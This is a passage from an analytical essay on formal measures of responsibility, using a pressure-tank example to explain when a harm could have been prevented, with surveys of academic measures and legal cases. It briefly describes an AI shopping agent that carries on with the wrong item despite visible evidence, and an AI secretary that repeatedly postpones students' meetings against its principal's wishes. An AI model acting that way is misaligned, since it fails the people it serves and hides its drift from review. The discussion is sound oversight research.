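For the original tank, the only state that matters at each step is "no shutdown ordered yet". The reviewer fills in this table from the bottom row upwards:

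| Step | Risk of rupture if she orders now | Lowest risk if she waits | $U$ | Best chance of rescue | Chance lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At step 7, for example, an order leaves a 0.60 risk of rupture and waiting leaves a risk of 1, so $U$ is 0.60. This is then the lowest risk she can achieve if she waits at step 6. Waiting before step 5 does not reduce the chance of rescue, because a shutdown at step 5 works as well as an earlier one. Waiting past step 5 lowers that chance by 0.15, waiting past step 6 by another 0.40, and waiting past step 7 by another 0.40, for a total of 0.95.

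The cut-off determines when the window closes. It closes after step 5 if the reviewer requires at least a 0.9 chance of rescue, after step 6 if the reviewer requires at least an even chance, and after step 7 if any chance counts. No single cut-off is correct. An even chance resembles the civil courts' "more likely than not" standard, but it would excuse a supervisor who ignored the tank at step 7, when she still had a 0.40 chance of saving it. That would be hard to accept if people were standing next to the tank.

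The cut-off also makes two equal losses look different. Waiting at step 6 and waiting at step 7 each reduce the chance of averting the harm by 0.40, but under the even-chance rule only waiting at step 6 closes the window. A reviewer who has the whole table should publish it, because the closing time is only one number taken from it.

With a cut-off above zero, a window can close and reopen. Suppose an unusually cold night lowers the pressure, so that a shutdown at step 8 would have a 0.80 chance of preventing the harm. On the even-chance rule, the window was closed at step 7 and is open again at step 8. The 0.40 at step 7 would already include the small probability of such a night. A single low value therefore doesn't establish the point of no return, because the chance has to stay that low. If the cut-off is zero, the window can't reopen, because when harm is certain under every policy,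 it is also certain from every state that can follow.

The same calculation works on much larger models. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) models a car that hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocks the view. The model has about 120,000 states and 400,000 transitions. For every state of the recorded run, the paper computes the lowest and highest probability of a collision that any reasonable driving policy could have produced. The gap between the two is the paper's "scope of agency".

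The average gap over the run was only 0.18, so the driving policy made little difference to the risk of collision for much of the run. The reviewer needs the lower curve by itself to tell whether the car had a window, because a gap of 0.18 could lie between risks of 0 and 0.18, where avoiding the collision is easy, or between 0.82 and 1, where it is nearly impossible.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues wanted the gap for another purpose, to judge whether the car behaved as if it were trying to hit the pedestrian. They found too little evidence in the recorded run, so they added similar scenarios with different ice, visibility and pedestrian behaviour. With 21 scenarios, they found evidence of intent. Such scenarios can show what a policy tends to do, but not that this collision was avoidable, because the window is a property of the run that actually happened.

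### Separating choice from luck

The supervisor lost the whole 0.95 through her own choices. If she had ordered a shutdown at step 6 and the shutdown had failed, the tank would still have ruptured, but most of the loss would have been bad luck. The recursion makes it possible to separate the two. Let $Q_t(s,a)$ be the risk that remains once the agent has chosen action $a$, assuming the best possible policy afterwards. It is the sum inside the recursion, before taking the minimum. The change in risk over one step is then

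$$U_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - U_t(s_t) = \big[Q_t(s_t,a_t) - U_t(s_t)\big] + \big[U_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - Q_t(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

The first bracket is the loss due to choice. It is zero if the agent took the safest action and positive otherwise, so no choice can score better than zero. The second bracket is the loss due to luck, which can be positive or negative and averages out to zero. Added up over the run, the two kinds of loss equal the final risk, which is 1 if the harm happened and 0 if it didn't, minus the risk at the start. For the tank, the starting risk was 0.05:

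| What happens | Loss due to choice | Loss due to luck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She orders at step 5 and the shutdown fails | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| She orders at step 6 and it fails | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| She orders at step 7 and it fails | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| She orders at step 8 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| She orders at step 7 and it works | 0.55 | −0.60 | −0.05 |

The third and last rows have the same loss due to choice, although the tank ruptures in the third and survives in the last. They are like Fischer's two drunk truck drivers, only one of whom hit somebody. A plant that investigates only ruptures will never investigate the case in the last row, even though the supervisor's choices removed more than half of her chance of rescue.

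A loss due to choice isn't necessarily a mistake. The recursion minimises the risk of one harm and ignores everything else, including the drawbacks of a shutdown, and a supervisor who stopped the plant for the slightest reason would be bad at her job. Giving up 0.15 at step 5 to avoid a needless shutdown might have been sensible, but giving up another 0.40 at step 6 is harder to defend.

The method also attributes a loss to the last moment when waiting still made a difference. In the simpler tank, where every shutdown up to step 7 works, waiting at steps 1 to 6 leaves the loss preventable, so the method attributes the whole loss to waiting at step 7. This is like the legal rule of last clear chance, applied to one person at different times. It assumes that someone who waited at step 6 could still be expected to act at step 7.

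### Which policy to assume

So far, we have computed $U$ under the best possible policy from each moment on. That is right for the physical window, which doesn't depend on what the agent knew, but in many models the best policy is unrealistic. For a driver, for example, the safest policy is presumably to stay parked. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore excluded policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. Without a limit like this, the window for every collision would stretch back to when the driver left home.

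A second option is to assume a competent agent. Suppose a competent supervisor at this plant would always spend one step phoning the technician before ordering a shutdown. If she took over at step 5, she would order the shutdown at step 6, with a 0.80 chance of saving the tank. The chance would be 0.40 if she took over at step 6, and zero at step 7. Every figure moves one step earlier, so the even-chance window closes after step 5. This benchmark is fairer to the person under review, but it can hide a fault in the procedure. If the phone call is pointless, the plant's rules reduce the chance of saving the tank, and only a comparison with the best policy will reveal this.

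The third option is to assume that the agent would have gone on behaving as she really would have. This can make a large difference when averting the harm takes several actions. Suppose a shutdown needs an order at one step and a confirmation at the next. The supervisor does neither, and if she had given the order, she would not have confirmed it. At step 5 she was able to order the shutdown and then confirm it, with a 0.95 chance of saving the tank. But if we change only her decision at step 5, she still doesn't confirm the order, and the tank ruptures.

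Moral philosophers know this problem from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's 1986 article *Oughts, Options, and Actualism*. Their Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job, so the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, even though nothing would prevent him from doing so. That would be worse than refusing and letting someone else write it.

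Possibilists think he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, think he ought to refuse, because they judge accepting by what would actually happen if he did. Critics of actualism usually object that it lets people escape obligations by having bad habits. Critics of possibilism object that if he follows only the first half of its advice, he brings about the worst result.

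On a crude actualist reading, the supervisor had no window, because at no step would a different action, followed by her usual behaviour, have saved the tank. Her second fault would then excuse her first, and a careless person would have a shorter window than a careful one, which can't be right for blame. Jackson and Pargetter's own view avoids this consequence. They hold that Procrastinate ought to refuse and also that he ought to accept-and-write, since that whole course of action is open to him too. An actualist can likewise say that the supervisor ought to have ordered-and-confirmed. This is another reason to define windows by policies rather than single actions.

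For blame, then, the reviewer should assume the best later behaviour the agent was capable of. If the supervisor would have been unconscious at the later step, no possibilist would say that the confirmation was an option for her. A panic she could not have controlled might also rule it out, but wanting a coffee would not.

Someone who has to decide whether to step in needs the actualist figure. If a colleague at step 5 knows that the supervisor could confirm her orders but never does, he should assume the tank will be lost unless he acts, and order the shutdown himself if he can. The same figure helps predict how AI agents will behave, and researchers can estimate it by re-running an agent from a saved state.

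The two figures are closer if the agent knows her weakness. At step 5, the supervisor could order the shutdown and ask the colleague to confirm it. That would save the tank with probability 0.95 even if she then went for coffee, so she had an effective action on either view. A reviewer who models only "order" and "wait" would miss this option.

### Other ways to score a run

Researchers have proposed several other measures of responsibility for a sequence of events. Some nearly reproduce the window, and others are easy to confuse with it.

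In *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Using General Power Indices*, Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues (2024) use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. They treat each state of a system as a player that chooses what happens next. In their example, a railway has three switches. The first sends a train to the left or right switch, and each of those can send it to its destination or onto an unfinished line, where it crashes. The train goes to the left switch and then crashes.

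To find each switch's share, we add the switches one at a time to a group that is free to act differently. A switch's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which the crash becomes avoidable when that switch is added. Changing the left switch alone is always enough to avoid the crash. Changing the first switch sends the train to the right switch, and nobody observed what the right switch would have done.

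On the "optimistic" version of the measure, the right switch would have helped, so the first and left switches get half each. On the "pessimistic" version, the right switch would have caused a crash unless it too was in the group, so the left switch gets two thirds and the other two get one sixth each. The right switch gets a share even though the train never reached it. A window could not include that switch, because a window is a stretch of the actual run.

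The optimistic version is closer. In *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*, Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025) prove that only states on the actual run can have a positive share of responsibility, and give an example in which the last state before the failure has none. By then every continuation led to the failure, whereas two states before it the system could still have turned back into a harmless loop. For harms of this kind, all the responsible states have equal shares.

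Of the nine steps before the rupture in the simpler tank, steps 1 to 7 would therefore get one seventh each, and steps 8 and 9 would get nothing. The steps with a positive share are exactly those in the window. But the size of each share is misleading because it depends on the window's length. If the supervisor had had 70 steps to act, each would get one seventieth, although ignoring the tank for longer is hardly less serious. The equal shares also don't reflect the difference between waiting at step 1, which was harmless, and waiting at step 7, which made the rupture unavoidable.

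De Giacomo and colleagues use temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the plant is eventually watered". An agent is *passively responsible* for an outcome if a different strategy would have prevented it, given what the environment did. In their example, a robot looking after a plant doesn't water it, no rain falls, and the plant dies. The robot is passively responsible because watering would have saved the plant.

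This test uses hindsight, so the robot is passively responsible even if it had to decide before it knew the weather and rain on top of watering would also have killed the plant. In that case, leaving the plant dry was no worse a gamble than watering it. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore add a stricter notion, *inexcusable* passive responsibility, which requires an alternative that would have worked this time and done at least as well in every kind of weather. The robot has an excuse if too much water is fatal, because neither watering nor leaving the plant dry meets that condition, but not if extra water does no harm.

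Both notions compare whole strategies and give a single verdict on the run, so neither identifies when the chance to prevent the harm ran out. They also treat bad luck differently from the recursion. Suppose engineers examine the wreck of the tank and find that a shutdown at step 7 would have worked. With the facts of that day held fixed, the supervisor could certainly have saved the tank at step 7. The recursion still assigns her a chance of 0.40, because that was the chance before anyone knew the outcome.

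Baier, Funke and Majumdar name both sides of this distinction in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*. Two people each choose heads or tails in secret, and the bad outcome is that the choices differ. One picks heads and the other tails. Each is *causally* responsible, because changing their own choice would have prevented the mismatch if the other's choice stayed fixed. Neither is *strategically* responsible, because that requires a state on the actual run from which the player had a strategy that was sure to work, given what the player could tell at the time. Collecting all such states would give something very similar to an informed window, except that strategic responsibility requires certainty, which the tank supervisor never had.

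*Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, the source of the campfire example, measures time instead of probability. The paper's formula for blame is

$$B = 1 - \frac{T(s_t,a_t)}{T^{+}(s_t)}$$

in its simplest form. $T(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected number of steps until the harm after the agent's action, and $T^{+}$ is the longest delay that the agent could have achieved, either now or from an earlier step (less the time that has passed since). If a careful camper could expect the forest to last 100 steps and a careless one cuts this to 20, the blame is 0.8. The careless camper can't erase it by behaving perfectly on the next step, because $T^{+}$ preserves the earlier opportunity. If the camper puts the fire out and the forest is safe again, $T$ rises and the blame disappears.

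The paper's test of this included a pyromaniac who would eventually burn the forest down anyway. In one version, the trained agent's blame was 0.989, almost the maximum, for its own unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's fire. Because there was no window for preventing "the forest burns", blaming the agent this much for the campfire is reasonable only if the harm is losing the forest early.

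The formula doesn't locate the closing end of the window for the tank. If a rescued tank would last another 1,000 steps and the supervisor always orders a shutdown at step 8, her blame is already 0.99 at step 1, although under a better policy she could have waited until step 5 without any loss. This is because the paper estimates $T$ from the agent's later behaviour, so waiting at step 1 means a rupture in 9 steps, whereas ordering a shutdown then means one in about 950. At step 9, when nothing could save the tank, her blame is about 0.999. This may not matter for training an agent, where only a penalty at the end of the episode counts, but a reviewer who looked for the step with the highest blame would pick one after the point of no return.

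The last measure concerns what one agent does to another's options. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, count how many moves another agent has that don't lead to a collision, and compare this with the number it would have had if the first agent had made a prescribed default move:

$$\text{reduction} = \frac{n_{\text{default}} - n_{\text{actual}}}{n_{\text{default}}}$$

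They place two agents on a narrow lane of grid cells. If agent 1 stays put, which is the default, agent 2 has six safe moves. If agent 1 moves one cell towards agent 2, agent 2 has five, a reduction of 1/6, or about 0.17. If agent 1 moves away, agent 2 has seven, and the reduction is about −0.17. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) extends this to smooth movement, such as a robot cutting across a pedestrian's path. It replaces the number of safe moves with the size of the range of accelerations that avoid a collision.

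A value of 1 means that the other agent has no safe move left. If it had one before, the first agent has closed the other's physical window for avoiding the collision. The measure is therefore useful for identifying who closed a window, which can't be determined from $U$ alone. Values below 1 are harder to interpret. Cutting six safe moves down to one gives 0.83, but the window is still open, and if the remaining move is to stand still, the other agent may be in no danger. A move can also be safe now but lead into a dead end, which the recursion would detect because it covers later steps.

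The choice of default matters here as much as the choice of benchmark policy did for the tank. An agent that makes its default move always scores zero, even if that move takes away the other agent's last way out. If the default on a road is to keep a constant speed, a driver who does so while a pedestrian is trapped in front of the car would score zero for the pedestrian's lack of options, even though braking might have saved the pedestrian.

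## Hidden failures and when an agent had grounds to act

We calculated the tank's physical window by assuming that everyone knew whether the valve was stuck, but the supervisor doesn't know. The valve sticks at step 2, and her only evidence until the rupture is a noisy sensor. To judge when she should have acted, a reviewer has to work out how likely a fault should have seemed to her at each step.

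Computer scientists call this situation partial observation. The agent receives signals that depend on the state of the world but can't see the state itself. It keeps a probability for each state it can't rule out and updates those probabilities with every signal.

### Updating on a noisy sensor

Suppose one valve in a hundred sticks, so the probability of a fault is 0.01 before any reading. For simplicity, the valve sticks at step 2 or not at all, and a stuck valve always leads to a rupture unless a shutdown works. The sensor reads high with probability 0.6 if the valve is stuck and 0.1 if it isn't.

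Updating is easiest with odds, the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault. A high reading multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and a low reading multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. The odds start at 0.01/0.99, and the sensor then reads low at step 2 and high at steps 3, 4 and 5.

Let a shutdown cost 1 and a rupture cost 5. A shutdown ordered by step 5 works with probability 0.95, so the loss it can be expected to prevent is the probability of a fault times 0.95 times 5. It is worth ordering if this comes to more than 1:

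| Step | Reading | Probability that the valve is stuck | Expected loss that a shutdown would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low | 0.4% | 0.02 |
| 3 | High | 2.6% | 0.12 |
| 4 | High | 13.9% | 0.66 |
| 5 | High | 49.2% | 2.34 |

A shutdown is not worthwhile at step 4 but clearly is at step 5, even though the valve is still slightly more likely to be working than stuck.

She could not reasonably wait at step 5 for one more reading. Even a low reading at step 6 would leave a 30% chance of a fault, which is enough to justify a shutdown, so the reading couldn't change her decision. Waiting for it would also cut the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.80. At step 4 she could reasonably wait, because the next reading could change her decision and a shutdown at step 5 would work just as well.

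The informed window therefore runs from step 5 to step 7, although the fault began at step 2. When the window closes depends on the next two sensor readings. A shutdown at step 7 works only 40% of the time, so it is worth ordering only if the probability of a fault is above 50%. One high reading at step 6 or 7 is enough to meet that condition. Two low readings would lower the probability to 16%, so the informed window would close after step 6.

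The opening end depends on the costs. If people were working next to the tank and a rupture cost 50, a single high reading would justify a shutdown, and the window would open at step 3. (She could still wait until step 5 without losing anything.)

The informed window also depends on whether each reading is independent evidence. If a loose wire can keep the sensor reading high for many steps, the second and third high readings add little to the first. If they add nothing, the probability stays at 2.6% and the informed window is empty. A reviewer therefore has to find out how the sensor fails as well as how often.

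A careful supervisor can also be unlucky. By step 6 she needs at least three high readings to justify a shutdown, and a stuck valve produces that many only about 68% of the time. In the other 32% of cases, a supervisor who weighed every reading correctly, and waited for as long as waiting did no harm, would never order a shutdown, and the tank would rupture without any mistake on her part.

### Knowing which action would work

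An agent may also know that a harm is coming and that some action would avert it, without knowing which action. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, describe a driver who sees that a self-driving truck has lost its brakes and is heading for the same junction. She can slow down or speed up, but only one of these will prevent a collision, and she can't tell which because she doesn't know how fast the truck is going. She slows down and they collide, when speeding up would have saved her.

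The driver knew that one of her options would prevent the collision, but she didn't know which one. Naumov and Tao conclude that she is not to blame. If her car had been self-driving and had received the truck's exact speed by radio, they would blame the car for making the same choice. The physical window was open in both versions, but only the self-driving car had an informed window.

On their definition, an agent is to blame for an outcome that occurred if a single action would have prevented it in every state the agent couldn't tell apart from the real one. *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (2018) gave a simpler definition based on the principle of alternative possibilities, but conceded that one can hardly blame people for not using a strategy they didn't know.

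The tank supervisor, by contrast, knows which action would work but not whether she needs it, and the definition handles this badly. In the simpler tank, where an early shutdown always works, shutting down prevents a rupture whether or not the valve is stuck, so she would be to blame for not stopping the plant at step 1, before anything had gone wrong. In the original tank, she would never be to blame because a shutdown can fail, which is also why she is never to blame under Jiang and Naumov's test. The definition ignores how likely the fault is and what a shutdown costs.

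Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023) face a similar difficulty in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*. They start from the kind of passive responsibility that the plant-watering robot had and look for a stricter version that accounts for the agent's knowledge. Their version requires only that the agent thought the outcome possible. Their agents never rule out the truth, so this requirement excuses nobody. They say that "reasonably likely" would be a better test, but their model has no probabilities.

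One of their examples shows why likelihood matters. A self-driving car reaches a junction and doesn't know whether another car has already crossed. It can be sure to avoid a collision by never moving, but then it is responsible for never getting across. A supervisor who shut the plant down whenever a fault was possible would have the same problem.

### Blame as a matter of degree

In *Responsibility and blame*, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern bring in probability by separating responsibility, which depends on the facts, from blame, which depends on what the agent believed before acting. The degree of responsibility is 1 if the outcome depended on the agent's act alone, 0 if the act wasn't a cause, and something in between if several causes were at work. The degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility:

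$$\text{blame} = \sum_{\text{situations}} \text{probability of the situation} \times \text{responsibility in that situation}$$

The probabilities are the agent's own, or whatever probabilities the reviewer thinks appropriate.

Their example is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle has live bullets and the others have blanks, and nobody knows which is which. They all fire and the prisoner dies. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. If the man with the live bullets had been wrongly certain that he had blanks, his responsibility would still be 1, but his blame would be 0.

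The sum can also include situations where it is already too late. In another of their examples, Suzy throws a rock at a bottle without knowing what Billy has done. She considers four situations equally likely. In one, Billy has already broken the bottle, so her responsibility would be 0. In another, their rocks hit it together and her responsibility would be 1/2. In the remaining two it would be 1. Her degree of blame is therefore 5/8. The same calculation can apply to a supervisor who isn't sure whether the point of no return has passed.

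If the tank supervisor goes home at step 4 and never orders a shutdown, her degree of blame is 0.139 × 0.95, or about 0.13. If she goes home at step 5 instead, it is about 0.47. These numbers are reasonable, but they leave out the cost of a shutdown.

Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner add costs in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Bob could have saved Tom by giving up his own life, and did nothing. His choice made all the difference to whether Tom lived, yet few people would blame him. Their formula compares what the agent did with an alternative:

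$$\text{blameworthiness} = \delta \times \frac{N - \max(c' - c,\, 0)}{N}$$

Here $\delta$ is how much more likely the harm was under the agent's action than under the alternative. The action's cost is $c$, and the alternative's is $c'$. $N$ has to be larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less the costs matter. If there are several alternatives, only the one with the highest score counts.

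With $N = 5$, the supervisor scores about 0.37 for going home at step 5 and about 0.11 for going home at step 4. With $N = 2$, the step 5 score falls to 0.23. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of $N$ is somewhat subjective.

The formula is useful for comparing failures, but it can't by itself determine when the informed window opens. The score is above zero as soon as a fault is possible, so the reviewer would have to choose a cut-off. The size of the harm also has no effect on the score unless the reviewer changes $N$ to reflect it. A rupture that kills three people and one that only spoils some equipment would score the same, although it makes sense to shut down much sooner to prevent the first. The expected-loss comparison in the table accounts for the size of the harm, so I think it is the better way to find when the window opens.

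### Whose beliefs count

All these calculations need a set of beliefs, but the formulas don't determine whose. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) say explicitly that their definition accepts any beliefs the reviewer chooses. These can be the beliefs the agent ought to have had, as with the drunk driver who thought an accident unlikely. For groups, they suggest using society's view of what a reasonable agent would believe, and add that the costs can be society's too. Using society's costs seems right for the tank, since a supervisor who cares little about ruptures shouldn't be judged by her own estimate of their cost.

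"What she ought to have believed" covers both how the world works and the situation at hand, which Chockler and Halpern treat as separate sources of uncertainty. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and a patient with high blood pressure dies from it. Given the doctor's actual beliefs, his degree of blame is 0. A lawyer might argue that he should have known about the danger, because the medical literature documents it well, and that he should then have checked the patient's blood pressure. Given the beliefs he would have had after doing both, his degree of blame is high.

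The doctor could have learned how the drug works by reading the literature, but he could have learned whether this patient had high blood pressure only by doing the test. Whether he should have done it depends on what a well-read doctor would have known beforehand, such as how common high blood pressure is and how easy it is to measure, and not on what the test would have found. The lawyer's argument for testing succeeds here because the test is quick and the condition is common. It would fail for an expensive test and a very rare condition, even if the patient happened to have that condition.

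Chockler and Halpern also mention the beliefs an agent has after the event, and report that different legal theories have used all three sets of beliefs. The later beliefs should not be used to find an informed window, because everyone knows the valve was stuck once the tank has burst. A reviewer who used that knowledge would say the window opened at step 2.

Some researchers now try to exclude later knowledge automatically when they train AI agents. *Of Errors and Echoes* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping agent that is asked for item A but selects item B (identifier K72). At step 2, the agent checks whether K72 is in stock. It then receives information that reveals the mismatch, but continues with K72 at step 3. Both steps act on the wrong item, but the paper classifies step 2 as an "inherited consequence" and step 3 as a "missed correction". A missed correction requires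 an existing error, visible evidence of it, and a feasible and permitted response that the agent didn't make. This is very close to the definition of an informed window.

An AI judge first reads the whole run and proposes up to six steps to examine. It then assesses these and two steps it didn't propose, using only what the agent could see at the time of each step. Later events can therefore affect which steps the judge examines, but not its verdict on them. Agents trained with these verdicts scored higher than the comparison methods on five of six benchmarks, at both model sizes tested. This is some evidence that the verdicts are useful for training, though the scores don't measure how often they were correct.

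Diao and colleagues count information as visible only if it is still in the agent's working memory after the software has cut or retrieved text. Baier and colleagues, in their game-theoretic account of responsibility, assume instead that players never forget, partly because an agent should have known the information that was available. For a supervisor who forgets the high reading at step 3, the second approach seems fairer, because she could have written it down. An AI agent usually can't control what its software deletes, so if a warning disappears that way, whoever designed the memory is responsible for the failure.

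### Looking as an action

The shopping agent could perhaps have looked up K72 at step 2 and discovered that it was the wrong item. Diao and colleagues don't blame it for not doing so, because nothing it could see revealed a mismatch. But an agent can often seek out information it lacks.

A longer version of Baier and colleagues' heads-or-tails game has this feature. A first player chooses between two modes. In one, two other players pick in secret, as before. In the other, the last player sees the result of a coin toss and then tries to match it. The last player alone is responsible for a mismatch in the open mode, because he saw the coin, but not in the secret mode, where he couldn't know which side to pick. If one person both chooses the mode and makes the last pick, she is responsible even for a mismatch in the secret mode, since she could have chosen to see the coin first.

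The tank supervisor is in a similar position if she can send a technician to check the valve. Suppose the check takes one step and always gives the right answer. Its value is how much it lowers the expected loss from shutdowns and ruptures, compared with the best she can do using the sensor alone. At step 2, before any reading, the check is worth about 0.02, or one-fiftieth of the loss from a shutdown. It is worth 0.07 after the high reading at step 3 and 0.27 after the one at step 4. At step 5 its value falls to 0.14 because waiting for the answer would now delay the shutdown.

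If a check costs 0.2, she should send the technician at step 4, before she has good enough grounds for a shutdown. At step 5 she should skip the check and order the shutdown. The informed window therefore opens one step earlier if the check counts as one of her actions.

With latent failures, operators probably often have enough evidence to justify investigating but not shutting down, because investigating is usually less disruptive. An operator who says "I didn't have enough evidence to shut down" may be right, and a reviewer should then ask whether there was enough evidence to investigate.

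### Inspection spacing and the P-F interval

Some failing parts give no warning on their own, so maintenance engineers inspect them at regular intervals. To choose the spacing, they use the P-F interval, the time between when an inspection could first detect that a part is failing (P, for potential failure) and when it breaks down (F, for functional failure). A worn bearing, for example, vibrates more than usual before it gets hot, and gets hot before it seizes, so the interval is longer for an engineer with a vibration meter than for one who feels the casing by hand.

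An inspection could find the tank's stuck valve from step 2, and the tank ruptures at step 10, which gives an interval of eight steps. (Strictly speaking, a stuck relief valve has already failed, and engineers call the search for such faults failure-finding. But the reasoning about spacing here is the same.)

Inspecting every eight steps would always catch the fault before the rupture, but possibly only at step 8 or 9, when it is too late to do anything. Inspections must be at most six steps apart to guarantee one between steps 2 and 7, and at most four steps apart to guarantee one by step 5, when a shutdown still has a 0.95 chance of working. A common rule of thumb, inspecting at half the P-F interval, also gives four steps here.

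If the plant inspects every twelve steps and the valve is equally likely to stick at any point in the cycle, the chance of an inspection between steps 2 and 7 is only one half, and the chance of one by step 5 is one third. A technician could carry out every inspection on time and never have an informed window for this fault.

In that case, the reviewer should turn to whoever decided how often to inspect. The reviewer has to show that the planner knew the P-F interval, or could have found it out, and that more frequent inspections would have been worth their cost. Showing that they would have caught the fault isn't enough, because that is true of nearly every fault.

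Some failures can't be detected in any single inspection. Baum and colleagues give the example of a research-group leader whose AI secretary handles her messages. The secretary may keep postponing meetings with students, and each postponement looks reasonable. She doesn't realize she objects until she looks back over a week of them. Baum and colleagues therefore recommend reviews on several timescales, from single actions to long stretches of work. If the harm is done within a few days, though, a weekly review will come too late, and reading individual messages more often may not reveal the pattern.

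### A duty before any warning

The technician who skipped the inspection may have had no warning that anything was wrong with the valve. If he is to blame, it must be because of a duty he already had. Baum and colleagues think such duties come with roles. A driver must guard against collisions and a surgeon against harm during operations, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

*United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a well-known American case, concerned a duty of this kind. A barge broke loose in New York Harbor, and a tanker's propeller made a hole near its bottom. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody knew it was leaking, and it sank. The tug crews had a physical window for pumping but no grounds to start. Judge Learned Hand held the barge's owner partly at fault for not having an attendant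 on board during working hours.

Hand proposed that an owner's duty depends on whether the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. This is essentially the comparison we used for the shutdown. It also shows that foreseeing a harm doesn't justify every precaution against it. Anyone who runs a pressurised tank can foresee that a valve may stick. At step 2, before any reading, the 1% chance of this is enough to justify a check with a burden of 0.01, but nowhere near enough to justify a shutdown, which has a burden of 1 and would prevent an expected loss of only about 0.05.

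A standing duty can therefore open the informed window before any warning, but only for precautions that are easy enough to take routinely. Without this limit, the informed window would be almost as long as the physical one, because people can nearly always look more often than they do. The effort must also include checks that find nothing. At a plant with a thousand valves like this one, checking each valve once would take a thousand checks to find about ten faults.

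The timing of the inspection also matters. If the technician's inspection was due at step 3, his informed window opened then, because he had a duty to look and looking would have revealed the fault. If it was due at step 1, he would have found a working valve, so skipping it would have been careless but would not have affected the rupture. A duty to look can open a window for catching a fault only once the fault exists. A duty to replace old valves could open a window earlier, since a new valve might not have stuck.

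Baum and colleagues' answerability without fault would be too strict as a rule about blame, because the supervisor could have shut the plant down at step 1 but had no good reason to do so.

They also argue that if nobody can properly oversee an AI system, the person responsible should delay deploying it. If no later inspection could reveal a failure in time, the decision to deploy may be the only time that person has both grounds to act and a way to prevent the harm.

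## Harms that several parties could have prevented

The person who decides to deploy an AI system is rarely the only one who could have prevented the harm it does. A manager, an operator, a colleague or another AI agent may also have had a chance, at a different time and with different information. Each has a separate window for preventing the same harm. These windows can overlap or follow one another, and there may be times when nobody had grounds to act.

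Suppose the technician was on site only for step 3, when he was due to inspect the tank's valve. Suppose also that the sensor read high at steps 3, 4 and 5. His informed window was step 3, and the supervisor's opened at step 5. At step 4, nobody had enough grounds to stop the plant. If the technician could have made up the inspection later in the day, their windows would have overlapped. If the inspection had been due at step 1, before the valve stuck, and the sensor had read low throughout, neither would have had an informed window, even though until step 7 a shutdown could still have saved the tank.

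Sometimes a group has a window to prevent a harm even though no member has one alone. If the supervisor and the plant manager must turn their keys together to trigger a shutdown, they can save the tank only by acting together. A reviewer who asks whether each could have saved it whatever the other did will conclude that nobody had a window.

### Responsibility gaps and diffusion

The computer scientist Pavel Naumov and his co-authors study such cases as problems of design. They describe a decision mechanism by listing who chooses, when they choose, and what outcome each combination of choices produces. They apply the strict test of counterfactual responsibility, which an agent meets only if it had a guaranteed way to prevent the harm. Jiang and Naumov use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a harm occurs and no single agent meets this test, and "diffusion of responsibility" for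 cases where more than one does.

In one example, two factories pollute a river and kill its fish. Either factory could have saved the fish by not polluting, so both are responsible, and each can blame the other.

Clemency for prisoners on death row has the opposite problem. In many American states, a prisoner escapes execution only if both the clemency board and the governor support his petition. Suppose they decide at the same moment, both refuse, and a DNA test later proves him innocent. Neither had a sure way to save him, because the other might have refused anyway. By the strict test, nobody is responsible for the execution, even though each refusal was enough to guarantee it.

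In practice the board decides first. Taking turns often helps, because whoever goes last knows what the others have done. Here it helps only if the board supports the petition, since the governor then has the final say and is responsible for a refusal. If the board refuses, the gap remains, because the governor cannot overrule the board and the board could not have guaranteed that the petition would succeed. Letting the governor go first produces the same gap with the roles reversed.

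Jiang and Naumov also give an example in which the order of choices does matter. Ann, Bob and Charles must send a woman and a man in matching costumes to the opening of a salsa competition. They independently choose red, white and blue, so they are out of the competition. None of them could have guaranteed a match. If Ann chooses first, either man can copy her, so both men are responsible for a failure. If she chooses last, she can copy either man, so she alone is responsible. However, taking turns never removes diffusion that exists when everyone chooses independently, because a strategy that works without knowing the others' choices still works when some of them are known.

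The gap in the clemency case depends heavily on requiring a guarantee. Suppose the governor grants 70% of such petitions that reach him. The board's support would then have given the prisoner a 70% chance of clemency, so the board had a physical window at any cut-off below 70%.

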